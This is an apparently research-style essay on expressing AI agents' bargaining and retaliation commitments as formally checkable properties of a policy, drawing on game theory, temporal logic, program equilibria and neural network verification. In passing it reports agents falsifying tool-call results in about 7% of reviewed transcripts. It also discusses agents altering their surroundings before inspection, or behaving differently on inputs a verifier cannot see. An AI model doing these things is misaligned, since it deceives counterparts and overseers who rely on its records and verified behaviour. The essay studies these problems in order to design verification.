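# Expressing behavioral commitments as formally checkable properties of a policy

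## What must be fixed before a commitment can be checked?

A behavioral commitment is a claim that an agent makes about how it will act in a stated range of situations, so that others will rely on it. Economists have studied such claims since the 1950s, in wage bargaining, trade negotiations and military deterrence. The same problem arises when AI systems negotiate with one another, but their behavior comes from a policy, which is a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. Unlike with a human negotiator, people can copy a policy, run it on test cases and sometimes read its weights, the numbers set by training. They could therefore conceivably turn a commitment into a property, a statement about a policy that is definitely true or false once its terms are fixed, and have another party check it.

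Here are two examples of commitments. In the first, two agents must agree on how to divide 100 units, and one claims that its policy will never accept less than 40. The second is made in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One player claims that its policy will defect after every defection by the other.

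### Why agents bind themselves, and why they may hurry

A negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, since the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he now prefers not to buy. A seller who knows of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller does not know of it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The floor of 40 works the same way. A counterpart who believes in it does best to offer 40 and keep 60, but one who does not may offer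 10.

A threat to retaliate is harder to believe, because once the defection has happened, the threat has failed to deter it, and following through may only prolong a damaging quarrel. Schelling concluded that a threat needs precise terms tied to observable actions. If the limits are vague, both sides will have a reason to decide that the threat does not apply.

If the first binding claim wins the bargain, each side wants to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this pressure could lead advanced AI systems to commit before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, so whichever commits first can influence what the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who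 swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it, they crash. Kokotajlo also imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but use different formulas for a fair division, so one sees bullying in a demand the other considers reasonable. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo was not certain that this is a big problem, and argued mainly that the stakes justify more thought.

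Slow checking can cause the same kind of crash. In an example from the 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each can verify the other's move only after a delay. The demands total 120%, whereas two floors of 40% would have left 20% to bargain over. The group noted that a promise to back down if the demands clash may not help, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more.

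Faster verification would ease this problem, but it would also make threats more believable. However, the essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that the target of a threat can decline to take part in checking when it requires effort from both sides.

### Five parts of a checkable claim

In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Europe, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. But it had not set the base amounts. Schelling pointed out that nobody could have told afterwards whether a given sum included a reward or a penalty, so the plan lacked credibility.

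A claim about a policy avoids this defect if it specifies five things: the policy it concerns, the inputs it covers, the predicate that must hold (a condition that each case either meets or fails), how often the predicate must hold, and what the verifier may see. With all five specified, the two example commitments might look like this.

| | Floor of 40 | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One fixed set of weights, plus the software that passes offers in and sends replies out | The same, plus the memory that holds the record of past rounds |
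| Inputs | Every history of up to 20 offers, in whole units, at which the policy must reply or propose | Every history of up to 200 rounds in which the other player defected in the last round |
| Predicate | The policy neither accepts nor proposes a share below 40 for itself | The next action is "defect" |
| How often | Always | With probability at least 99.9%, on histories from a stated distribution |
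| Verifier's view | Replies to histories of the verifier's choosing | The weights |

Other choices are possible in every row, and some of them change what the commitment is worth.

**The policy.** Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe an AI agent as a reasoning engine plus a harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and contact with the user. The same network weights may act differently in a different harness, so a claim about the weights alone does not bind the deployed system. The agent's owner could identify the exact files by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. But a hash would not stop the agent from arranging for a second system to sign a deal at 30 or, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns, from changing something in its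 surroundings before it opens itself to inspection.

**The inputs and the predicate.** Researchers who verify neural networks usually write a property as a precondition P, which picks out the relevant inputs, and a demand Q on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the standard form for a network f: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. For the response half of the bargaining floor, x is a history ending in an offer, P is "the offer is below 40" and Q is "the reply is not an acceptance". The set of histories the claim ranges over, written down in advance, is its specified input space.

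The everyday wording of both commitments leaves loopholes. "Never accept less than 40" still lets a policy propose 30 for itself, so the table covers proposals too. A policy that always defects satisfies "defect after every defection" but gives the other player no reason to cooperate. The retaliating player would need a second property covering what happens after cooperation. Schelling analyzed a game with this feature, in which a player must both threaten to punish one choice and promise not to exploit the other.

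Some predicates cannot be handled this way. Hua and colleagues separate objective rules, such as never sending money to a particular account number, from subjective ones, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. A floor of 40 units is objective if the units are dollars. If the agents are dividing patents or territory, someone has to judge what a share is worth, and that judgment becomes an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect.

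**How often.** Both commitments are naturally read as "always", but that may be impossible to establish, and many networks choose their actions partly at random. A weaker claim limits the violation rate, the probability that the policy breaks its commitment on an input drawn from a stated distribution D. For the floor, the claim would be that this rate is at most some small number ε.

Small values of ε can mislead in two ways. If a policy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each decision, the probability that it fails at least once in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The claim therefore has to specify whether ε applies to a single decision or to a whole negotiation. The violation rate also depends on D. If only 1% of the offers in D are below 40, a policy that accepts all of them has a violation rate of only 1%.

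What a verifier can check depends on what it is allowed to see. With samples, it observes the policy in situations it did not choose. With queries, it chooses the situations. With access to the weights, it can also analyze the network directly. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggested that two networks that cannot interpret each other might still use such access by each running a copy of the other in invented scenarios, including one that offers a chance to betray.

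The difference is especially important for retaliation. If the threat works, the other player never defects, so samples from normal play carry no information about whether the policy would retaliate. The relevant histories are off-path, meaning that they do not occur when everyone plays as expected. With queries, we can give the policy a history that contains an invented defection and see how it responds.

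### Provers and verifiers

The agent that makes a commitment has an interest in its acceptance, whether or not it is true. Theoretical computer science has a standard model for this situation, the interactive proof. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define it as an exchange of messages between a powerful but untrusted prover, which argues for a claim, and a weaker verifier, which asks questions that may depend on random choices and then accepts or rejects. Two conditions make the exchange worth having:

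- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept. In their definition this happens with probability 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability greater than some δ, the soundness error.

The roles that Chen and colleagues describe for overseeing AI outputs also apply to commitments, though they do not discuss them. The committing agent, or its developer, is the prover, and the counterpart is the verifier. Soundness protects the counterpart from bluffs. Completeness matters to the committing agent because a true commitment gives it no bargaining advantage if it cannot demonstrate it.

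Repetition reduces the soundness error. Suppose one run of a test accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, whatever the prover does. If the verifier runs it ten times with fresh random choices and rejects if any run fails, a false claim survives with probability at most 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Twenty runs bring this below one in a million. In the protocols that Chen and colleagues build on, σ repetitions likewise reduce the error to 2^−σ but multiply the communication by σ. The calculation depends on the bound for a single run, however. If a test only makes random offers between 50 and 100, no number of repetitions will expose a policy that accepts 30.

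In a proof system, soundness holds against every prover, even one with unlimited computing power. In an argument system, it holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A puzzle described in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) illustrates the difference. The verifier picks a random output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and asks for the input that produced it. A prover with limited computing power almost never succeeds, but one with unlimited power always does. Argument systems rely on cryptographic problems of this kind, and a prover running in more than polynomial time can break them, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation.

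Arguments often require fewer resources in return. For one class of computations, Chen and colleagues give a proof system in which the number of message rounds grows with the computation's depth, and an argument system in which it stays constant.

### Before, during and after the action

A verifier can act at three moments. First, it can certify the policy before anyone relies on the commitment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reviews methods for doing this with policies learned by trial and reward. Its list of remaining challenges includes recurrent policies (which carry a memory from step to step), multi-agent systems and long horizons, all three of which the retaliation example combines.

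The verifier can also check each action before it takes effect, without examining the policy, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Or it can check the record for breaches afterward and impose a penalty.

The insurance scheme of Hua and colleagues takes this last approach. An agent's provider registers a promise made up of a predicate over the recorded trace of the agent's actions, the predicate's parameters, a payout and a reserve of money. For example, the promise might be that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The provider deposits the reserve on a blockchain along with hashes of the predicate and parameters, so that it cannot quietly change the terms. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to hand over the trace, and it loses the claim if the trace is missing or does not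 match hashes that the system recorded during the session.

On three sets of test tasks, the scheme detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Many misses occurred because the relevant facts, such as a user's permission, appeared only in unstructured conversation. When Hua and colleagues changed the harness to record these facts in structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false positives to 7.4%. The scheme assumes that the harness records the agent's actions accurately. The agent's own account would not be reliable enough. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the platform Hugging Face, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

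The scheme suits promises to a user, who loses by a breach and so has reason to report it, but it would fit the two example commitments badly. A counterpart who gets the floor-of-40 policy to accept 35 gains 5 units from the breach and can agree beforehand not to file a claim. A player who defects and escapes retaliation has no reason to complain either. Schelling made this distinction in 1956. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who may release the promisor, whereas a bargaining position or a threat works only if the other party has no such power. Someone else would therefore have to hold the claim, as in the house buyer's bet, and even then the seller could try to pay that third party to give it up. The penalty would also have to exceed the gain from a breach, so for the floor it would have to be more than 39 units.

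Detection can support commitments indirectly by building a record of an agent's behavior that later counterparts consult. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that this may not work well when stakes rise over time, because most agents would keep their word while little is at stake, whatever they intend to do later. A commenter replied that the problem partly corrects itself, because if honesty in small matters persuades nobody, fewer dishonest agents will bother with it, and it will become better evidence again.

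## Which commitments can be written as precise properties?

The floor of 40 forbids an action in certain situations, whereas the threat to retaliate requires an action after a certain event. Both can be expressed in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify what programs must and must not do.

### Four forms of commitment

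A temporal formula describes a run, which is one course of play from its first step onward. In the bargaining example, each step contains an offer and the policy's reply. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each step is a round and contains both players' actions. In *PROMOCA* (2016), Günay, Liu and Zhang present a tool for checking whether agents keep their commitments, and define three of the operators we need:

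- G φ ("globally"): φ holds at this step and at every later one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at this step or at some later one.
- P≥x(φ): φ holds with probability at least x.

A fourth operator, X φ, means that φ holds at the next step. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The proposition *low* means that the offer is below 40, *accept* means that the policy accepts it, *other* means that the other player defects in this round, and *own* means that the policy defects in this round.

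| Form | Formula | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prohibition | G(*low* ⇒ ¬*accept*) | Whenever the offer is below 40, do not accept it |
| Response with a deadline | G(*other* ⇒ X *own*) | After a defection, defect in the next round |
| Response without a deadline | G(*other* ⇒ X F *own*) | After a defection, defect in some later round |
| Probabilistic response | G(*other* ⇒ P≥0.9(X *own*)) | After a defection, defect in the next round with probability at least 0.9 |

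Small changes to a formula can change the commitment. Since F includes the present step, G(*other* ⇒ F *own*) would count the policy's defection as punishment even if it came in the same round as the other player's, before the policy could have seen that defection. The X in the table prevents this. If the game has a last round, the claim has to exempt the other player's defection in that round, because there is no next step.

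The position of the probability operator matters more. In the table it is inside the formula, which the logic PCTL allows, and applies to each decision separately. Günay and colleagues put it on the outside, so P≥0.9(G(*other* ⇒ X *own*)) requires at least a 90% chance that an entire run contains no lapse. A policy that retaliates with an independent probability of 0.9 each time satisfies the formula in the table, but has only about a 12% chance of no lapse over 20 defections. The outside version also depends on how often the other player defects, so nobody can evaluate it from the policy alone.

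### What a deadline changes

If a policy's owner promises that it will retaliate in the round after a defection, that commitment is a safety property. Any violation of a safety property happens at a definite point and nothing later can repair it, so a finite record is enough to show the violation. For example, the commitment has failed if the other player defects in round 10 and the policy cooperates in round 11.

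If the owner promised only that the policy would retaliate eventually, no finite record of play could show that the promise was broken, because even after a thousand rounds of cooperation the policy might defect in the next one. Such a promise is a liveness property, which *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines as one that every finite sequence of steps can be extended to satisfy. Schelling's advice to tie threats to precise terms applies here, because a player who threatens to punish "eventually" can always claim that the time has not yet come.

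Every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, a theorem that Tripakis credits to Alpern and Schneider (1985), among others. Some commitments clearly combine the two. For example, a bargainer might claim that it will never accept less than 40 (safety) and that, if offers of 40 or more keep coming, it will eventually accept one (liveness). A counterpart would care about both, since a policy that rejects every offer satisfies the safety property.

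Safety and liveness also need different proofs. To prove a safety property, it is enough to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the bad event. Proving liveness usually requires a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of rounds left until punishment. If that number never starts above five, the policy punishes within five rounds, and its owner could have claimed that deadline instead of only eventual punishment.

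Adding any fixed deadline turns the threat into a safety property. In *Model Checking Real-Time Conditional Commitment Logic using Transformation*, El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2017) attach such deadlines to the operators. In one of their examples, the software that controls an aircraft's landing gear commits to the pilot to retract the gear and close the doors once the pilot has pushed up the handle. With a plain F, the software could keep this commitment by retracting the gear an hour later, so they use F≤15 instead, which allows 15 units of time. In the same notation, G(*other* ⇒ F[1..3] *own*) requires retaliation within three rounds.

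With a deadline, retaliation can also be written in the form researchers use to verify neural networks, which pairs a precondition on the input with a requirement on the output. Here the input is the history. For retaliation in the next round, the precondition is that the other player defected in the last round. For the three-round deadline, it is that the other player defected three rounds ago and the policy has cooperated in both rounds since. In both cases, the requirement is that the policy defects now. Retaliation without a deadline cannot be written this way, because no single action violates it.

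The deadline must still be early enough for retaliation to matter. In a game of 200 rounds, "eventually" means "by round 200". A policy could ignore every defection until the last round, defect then, when it has nothing to lose, and still keep its commitment to retaliate against everyone who defected earlier.

Probabilistic commitments concern the chances of many possible runs, so they are neither safety nor liveness properties. One failure to retaliate is compatible with a retaliation rate of 0.9, but a record can still provide strong evidence. If a policy's rate is at least 0.9 at every defection, the chance that it retaliates against 10 or fewer of 20 defections is below 1 in 100,000.

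### Three strategies as automata

Many well-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are automata, which have a few states, one action for each state and a rule for moving between states. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) describes three that retaliate. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Generous tit-for-tat answers a defection with a defection only some of the time, which we set at 90%. All three start in the state Peace.

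| Strategy | State and action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Peace: cooperate | Peace | Punish |
| | Punish: defect | Peace | Punish |
| Grim trigger | Peace: cooperate | Peace | Punish |
| | Punish: defect | Punish | Punish |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Peace: cooperate | Peace | Punish (90%) or Peace (10%) |
| | Punish: defect | Peace | Punish (90%) or Peace (10%) |

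The last column is enough to test the retaliation formulas. In tit-for-tat and grim trigger, every defection leads to Punish, so both strategies retaliate in the next round. They therefore also satisfy the weaker formulas with a later deadline, no deadline or a probability of 0.9.

Generous tit-for-tat satisfies the probabilistic formula but fails all the others, including the one with no deadline. After a defection, it has a 10% chance of going to Peace, and if the other player then cooperates for the rest of the game, it never punishes the defection. A policy that always waits 1,000 rounds before punishing would satisfy the formula with no deadline but fail the probabilistic one, so neither commitment implies the other.

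The retaliation formulas do not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, which matters to anyone who might defect by mistake. Two other formulas do distinguish them. Tit-for-tat satisfies G(¬*other* ⇒ X ¬*own*), which requires cooperation after every cooperation, while grim trigger fails it once it has begun to punish. Grim trigger satisfies G(*other* ⇒ X G *own*), which requires permanent defection after any defection, and tit-for-tat fails it. If a policy cooperates in the first round, answers every cooperation with cooperation and answers every defection with defection, all of its actions are fixed, so verifying these three properties proves that it plays tit-for-tat, whatever its internal workings.

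The three automata were easy to check because each has only two states and four transitions. A neural network that remembers 200 rounds has no such small table of states and transitions, and checking the same formulas on it can take far more computation.

### Histories that never occur

When two tit-for-tat players meet, both cooperate in every round. If we replace one of them with a policy that always cooperates, the run stays the same. On this run, G(*other* ⇒ X *own*) is true of both policies, even though only tit-for-tat would have retaliated against a defection. This is because the other player never defects, and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

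A commitment to retaliate therefore has to be a property of the policy over all histories, including the off-path ones. Game theorists already define strategies this way. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), Kang defines a strategy as a function that assigns a distribution over actions to every possible history. The commitment is then that the policy defects after every history in which the other player defected in the last round. With two players and two actions each, there are 4ⁿ histories of n rounds, or more than 10¹²⁰ when n is 200, and play follows only one of them.

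In a tournament between language models and classical strategies, Singh and colleagues measured how often a player defected immediately after its opponent did. The measure is undefined when neither player ever defects.

Some theoretical guarantees have the same limit. Kang proved that, under certain assumptions, AI agents that learn about their opponents from past play will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof covers only behavior along the path that play takes, and it relies on earlier work showing that agents need not make correct predictions about histories they never reach. This may be enough to forecast market prices, but not to check a threat, which can concern what an agent would do in a situation that never arises.

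Economists deal with such histories through subgame perfection. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every possible history onward, which excludes any threat that a player would prefer not to carry out. Even such a threat could be credible if a counterpart can check the policy and its owner cannot replace it in time. For example, once a verifier has established that the policy defects after every defection, it no longer matters whether the owner would regret retaliating.

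The claim must cover every history that some behavior by the other player could produce, but it can leave out other off-path histories. For example, no opponent can bring about a history in which tit-for-tat defects without provocation in round 3, because that would break tit-for-tat's own rule.

### Abreu and Gul's stubborn bargainers

Economics has a formal version of the floor of 40. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, 2000) models two players dividing a sum that is worth less to them the longer they take to agree. Each player is either rational or, with a small probability, a stubborn type who always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that share and rejects everything else.

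At every history, a stubborn type that insists on 40 out of 100 proposes 40 for itself and accepts an offer if and only if the offer is at least 40. This property is stricter than the floor, since it also rules out a policy that demands 90 or refuses to agree to anything.

The players in the model cannot inspect each other's type, so rational players pretend to be stubborn, and each waits for the other to give in. Suppose that both demand 60, and that they are equally impatient and equally likely to be stubborn. A rational player would get 40 by giving in at once. Waiting might get it 60, but in equilibrium the delay reduces the expected value of waiting to no more than 40. If stubborn types are rare, the two players therefore lose about 20 of the 100 units to delay.

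A player who could prove that it was stubborn would avoid this loss, because a rational opponent would accept 40 immediately. But if both players could prove they were stubborn, they would never agree, which is the same problem that makes commitment races dangerous.

### Logics with an operator for commitment

The formulas so far don't represent one agent owing something to another. Researchers on multi-agent systems, building on Munindar Singh's work from the 1990s, represent a commitment as an object with a debtor, who makes it, and a creditor, who receives it. Günay and colleagues describe its life cycle with the example of a merchant who commits to deliver goods if a customer pays. The commitment is conditional until the customer pays, and then becomes active. After that, the merchant can fulfill or violate it, or the customer can release the merchant from it. A refund may count as compensation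 for a violation.

El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2011), in *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time*, built commitments into the logic itself. They started from computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas describe a branching tree of possible futures. A formula in CTL can require something on all branches or on at least one. Their extension, CTLC, adds three operators:

- C(i, j, φ): agent i commits to agent j to bring about φ.
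- Fu(C(i, j, φ)): i has fulfilled this commitment.
- Vi(C(i, j, φ)): i has violated it.

El Menshawy and colleagues base their definitions on which states of the system the agents can tell apart. They define a set of accessible states, each linked to the current state through another, intermediate state. The debtor cannot tell the current, intermediate and accessible states apart, and the creditor cannot tell the intermediate state from the accessible one. The commitment holds if at least one state is accessible and φ is true in all accessible states. The debtor fulfills it when the system later reaches an accessible state. A later state counts as a violation if no accessible state lies in its past or in any of its possible futures. The debtor can then no longer make up for the violation, as with the breach of a safety property.

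Researchers check such formulas with a model checker, a program that explores all possible behaviors of a finite system. El Menshawy and colleagues extended the model checker MCMAS and tested it on NetBill, a protocol for online purchases. They also showed how to convert the model-checking problem for commitments in polynomial time into one for CTLK, a logic that adds operators for knowledge to CTL. In this sense, checking formulas about commitments is not much harder than checking formulas about what agents know.

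The 2017 paper by El Menshawy and colleagues, which contains the landing-gear example, adds conditions and deadlines. Model checking for the paper's logic is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the system's description, but the known algorithms may take exponential time. For MITL and BMTL, two other logics that handle deadlines, model checking is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory can grow exponentially. The researchers ran 12 experiments on an ordering protocol, increasing the number of agents from 3 to 66.

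Günay and colleagues use a probabilistic formula to define when an agent complies with its commitments. For each commitment, they require P≥θ(G(*active* ⇒ F(*fulfilled* ∨ *released*))), which means that, with probability at least θ, whenever the commitment is active, it is eventually fulfilled or released. Suppose a manufacturer can service an engine on time only if a supplier delivers the parts, and the manufacturer believes the supplier will do so with probability 0.9. The manufacturer then complies at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.95.

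This formula works for a merchant's promise but would need two changes to work for a threat. First, it would have to stop counting a release by the creditor as compliance. Second, the model would have to let the other player do anything. Günay and colleagues calculate the probability from the agent's beliefs about how others will behave, so an agent that believes the other player will never defect complies with a commitment to retaliate, even if it would do nothing after a defection.

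All of these tools require someone to write out a finite model with named states and explicit rules. Günay and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The tools could check a negotiation protocol or a policy as simple as tit-for-tat, but they do not take a trained neural network as input.

### Commitments that refer to another agent's program

An agent might also want its action to depend on the other agent's policy, as in "I will cooperate if I can prove that you will cooperate." This would be especially useful in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players have no past actions to reward or punish and ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

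In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a different version of the game, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. For example, Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and if one player switched to another program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect. However, CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself with one renamed variable.

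Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that look for proofs instead of identical text. Their program DUPOC(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot(k), searches all strings of up to k characters for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates.

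Two copies of DupocBot are harder to predict. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which depends on what the other can prove. Both cooperate if k is large enough, although when Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, some 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both copies would defect. The proof that they cooperate uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let *c* be the statement that both copies cooperate.

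1. If *c* has a proof of at most k characters, both copies will find it and cooperate. The proof system can establish this fact from the source code.
2. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, then *c* is true".
3. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The proof system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together, these two results give a proof of *c*, so by step 1 both copies cooperate.
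4. Step 3 has shown that if Ψ has a proof, then *c* is true. But this is just what Ψ means, so we have now proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 gives an actual proof of *c*. Both copies find it and cooperate.

The value of k must be large enough for these proofs to fit within the limit. Critch had earlier proved a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length.

The same argument can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of CupodBot find such proofs and defect, even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot.

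Critch and colleagues also considered programs that act partly at random. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, both then cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote out this theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They confirmed that two DupocBots cooperate when the proof system consists of the standard axioms for whole numbers plus symbols for the two actions. They also determined what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it defects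 and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve such programs. The other nine depend on an open problem about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search has failed. So we may not know what two agents will do when they meet, even if their conditional commitments are only a few lines long.

Agents may also have only partial information about each other's source code. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this partial transparency by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs that its opponent might be. A modified DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a caution level α. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be a program that it could not prove would cooperate.

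They calculated the equilibria for a set of eight programs while varying transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. With α at 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, full cooperation was not an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 but was at 0.48. With α at 1, full cooperation was an equilibrium only at full transparency.

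The information is useful only if it reveals something about behavior. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the pure equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect. Such a switch is possible, for example, when a counterpart can observe a policy only on a fixed set of test inputs, because the policy can change its behavior on all other inputs without detection.

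### Why this does not carry over directly to neural networks

Two neural networks cannot simply replace these programs and search for proofs about each other's weights, partly because the proofs would be too long. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to identify the opponent's program. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, this would take 16 billion bits. The time needed to search all possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues found the searches impractical to run even for their short programs, so instead of running them, they proved what the programs would do.

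Critch and colleagues pointed out that a program could be much faster if it tried promising proofs first. Two copies of DupocBot would cooperate in a fraction of a second if each began with the known proof that they cooperate. But for a trained network, there is usually no known proof to try first.

Network weights are also harder to reason about than source code. DupocBot's rule for when to cooperate is a single line of its program. Lin and colleagues argue that a network's weights describe its behavior in an opaque, unstructured way, and that many different sets of weights can describe the same behavior. DupocBot might defect against a network that always cooperates with it, because it cannot find a proof that the network cooperates. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage of DupocBot, since it rewards agents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

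Lin and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. That limit seems less of an obstacle here. DupocBot avoids it by stopping its search once it has tried every proof of up to k characters. If a network's inputs have a fixed size, there are only finitely many of them, so a computer could in principle try them all, but the amount of computation required makes this difficult.

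Another gap is in step 1 of the argument for cooperation, which relies on DupocBot's rule of cooperating whenever it finds a proof. An ordinary network has no such rule, but its developer could add one to the harness as a small program that searches for proofs and overrides the network's choice. The counterpart would then mainly need to verify that program and its control over the final action.

Lin and colleagues propose a different solution, in which agents write their policies as readable source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and revises its own agent's code in response. They report that this worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid. However, a language model can misread code, so its interpretation is not a proof. DupocBot is safe from exploitation only because its proof system never proves anything false.

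## Can a property be established for every input?

A policy that violates its floor of 40 on one history in a billion still violates it, and a counterpart who finds that history can exploit it. To establish that a policy never violates its floor, a verifier has to rule out violations everywhere in the specified input space. The verifier can analyze the policy on its own or question a prover who has already done the analysis. The methods for both come mostly from work on aircraft, robots and computer chips, so applying them to commitments is an extrapolation.

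### Checking one decision at a time

The simplest check covers a single decision in isolation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* calls it step-wise verification. The precondition becomes a set of inputs, and the requirement on the output becomes a set of outputs that none of those inputs may produce.

For example, suppose a bargaining policy reads an offer and its owner's urgency, a number that is higher when the owner needs a deal soon. It accepts when

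ReLU(offer − 35) + 3·urgency − 8 > 0

and otherwise refuses. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 if not, and many neural networks consist largely of such units. The input set contains every whole-number offer from 0 to 39, combined with any urgency between 0 and 1. The forbidden outputs are scores above 0.

A constraint solver searches the input set for a violation. The graph of ReLU is a straight line on each side of 0, so the solver can treat the two sides as separate cases:

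- For offers up to 35, the score is 3·urgency − 8. This is positive only if urgency is above 2⅔, which the input set excludes.
- For offers from 36 to 39, the score is offer + 3·urgency − 43, which is at most 39 + 3 − 43 = −1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the policy refuses every offer below 40. If one did, the solver would return the offer and urgency that cause it, and anyone could confirm the violation by running the policy once on those values.

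Bound propagation avoids separate cases by passing whole ranges through the network. If the offer is between 0 and 39, then offer − 35 is between −35 and 4, and its ReLU is between 0 and 4. Since 3·urgency is between 0 and 3, the score is between −8 and −1, which again proves the property. The computed range always contains every score the policy can produce, but it may also contain scores it cannot produce, so the result is inconclusive if the range overlaps with the forbidden outputs.

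Suppose the network computed 3·urgency as 5·urgency − 2·urgency, using two separate units. A program that tracks only ranges ignores that both units take the same input, so it combines the highest value of 5·urgency (5) with the lowest value of 2·urgency (0). The upper bound becomes 4 + 5 − 0 − 8 = 1, so the program cannot rule out an acceptance, although none is possible.

Splitting the input set solves this problem. For urgency between 0 and 0.5, the upper bound is 4 + 2.5 − 0 − 8 = −1.5. For urgency between 0.5 and 1, it is 4 + 5 − 1 − 8 = 0. Neither bound is above 0, so the floor holds on both halves. Verifiers repeat this splitting, a method called branch and bound, until they have settled every piece or run out of time.

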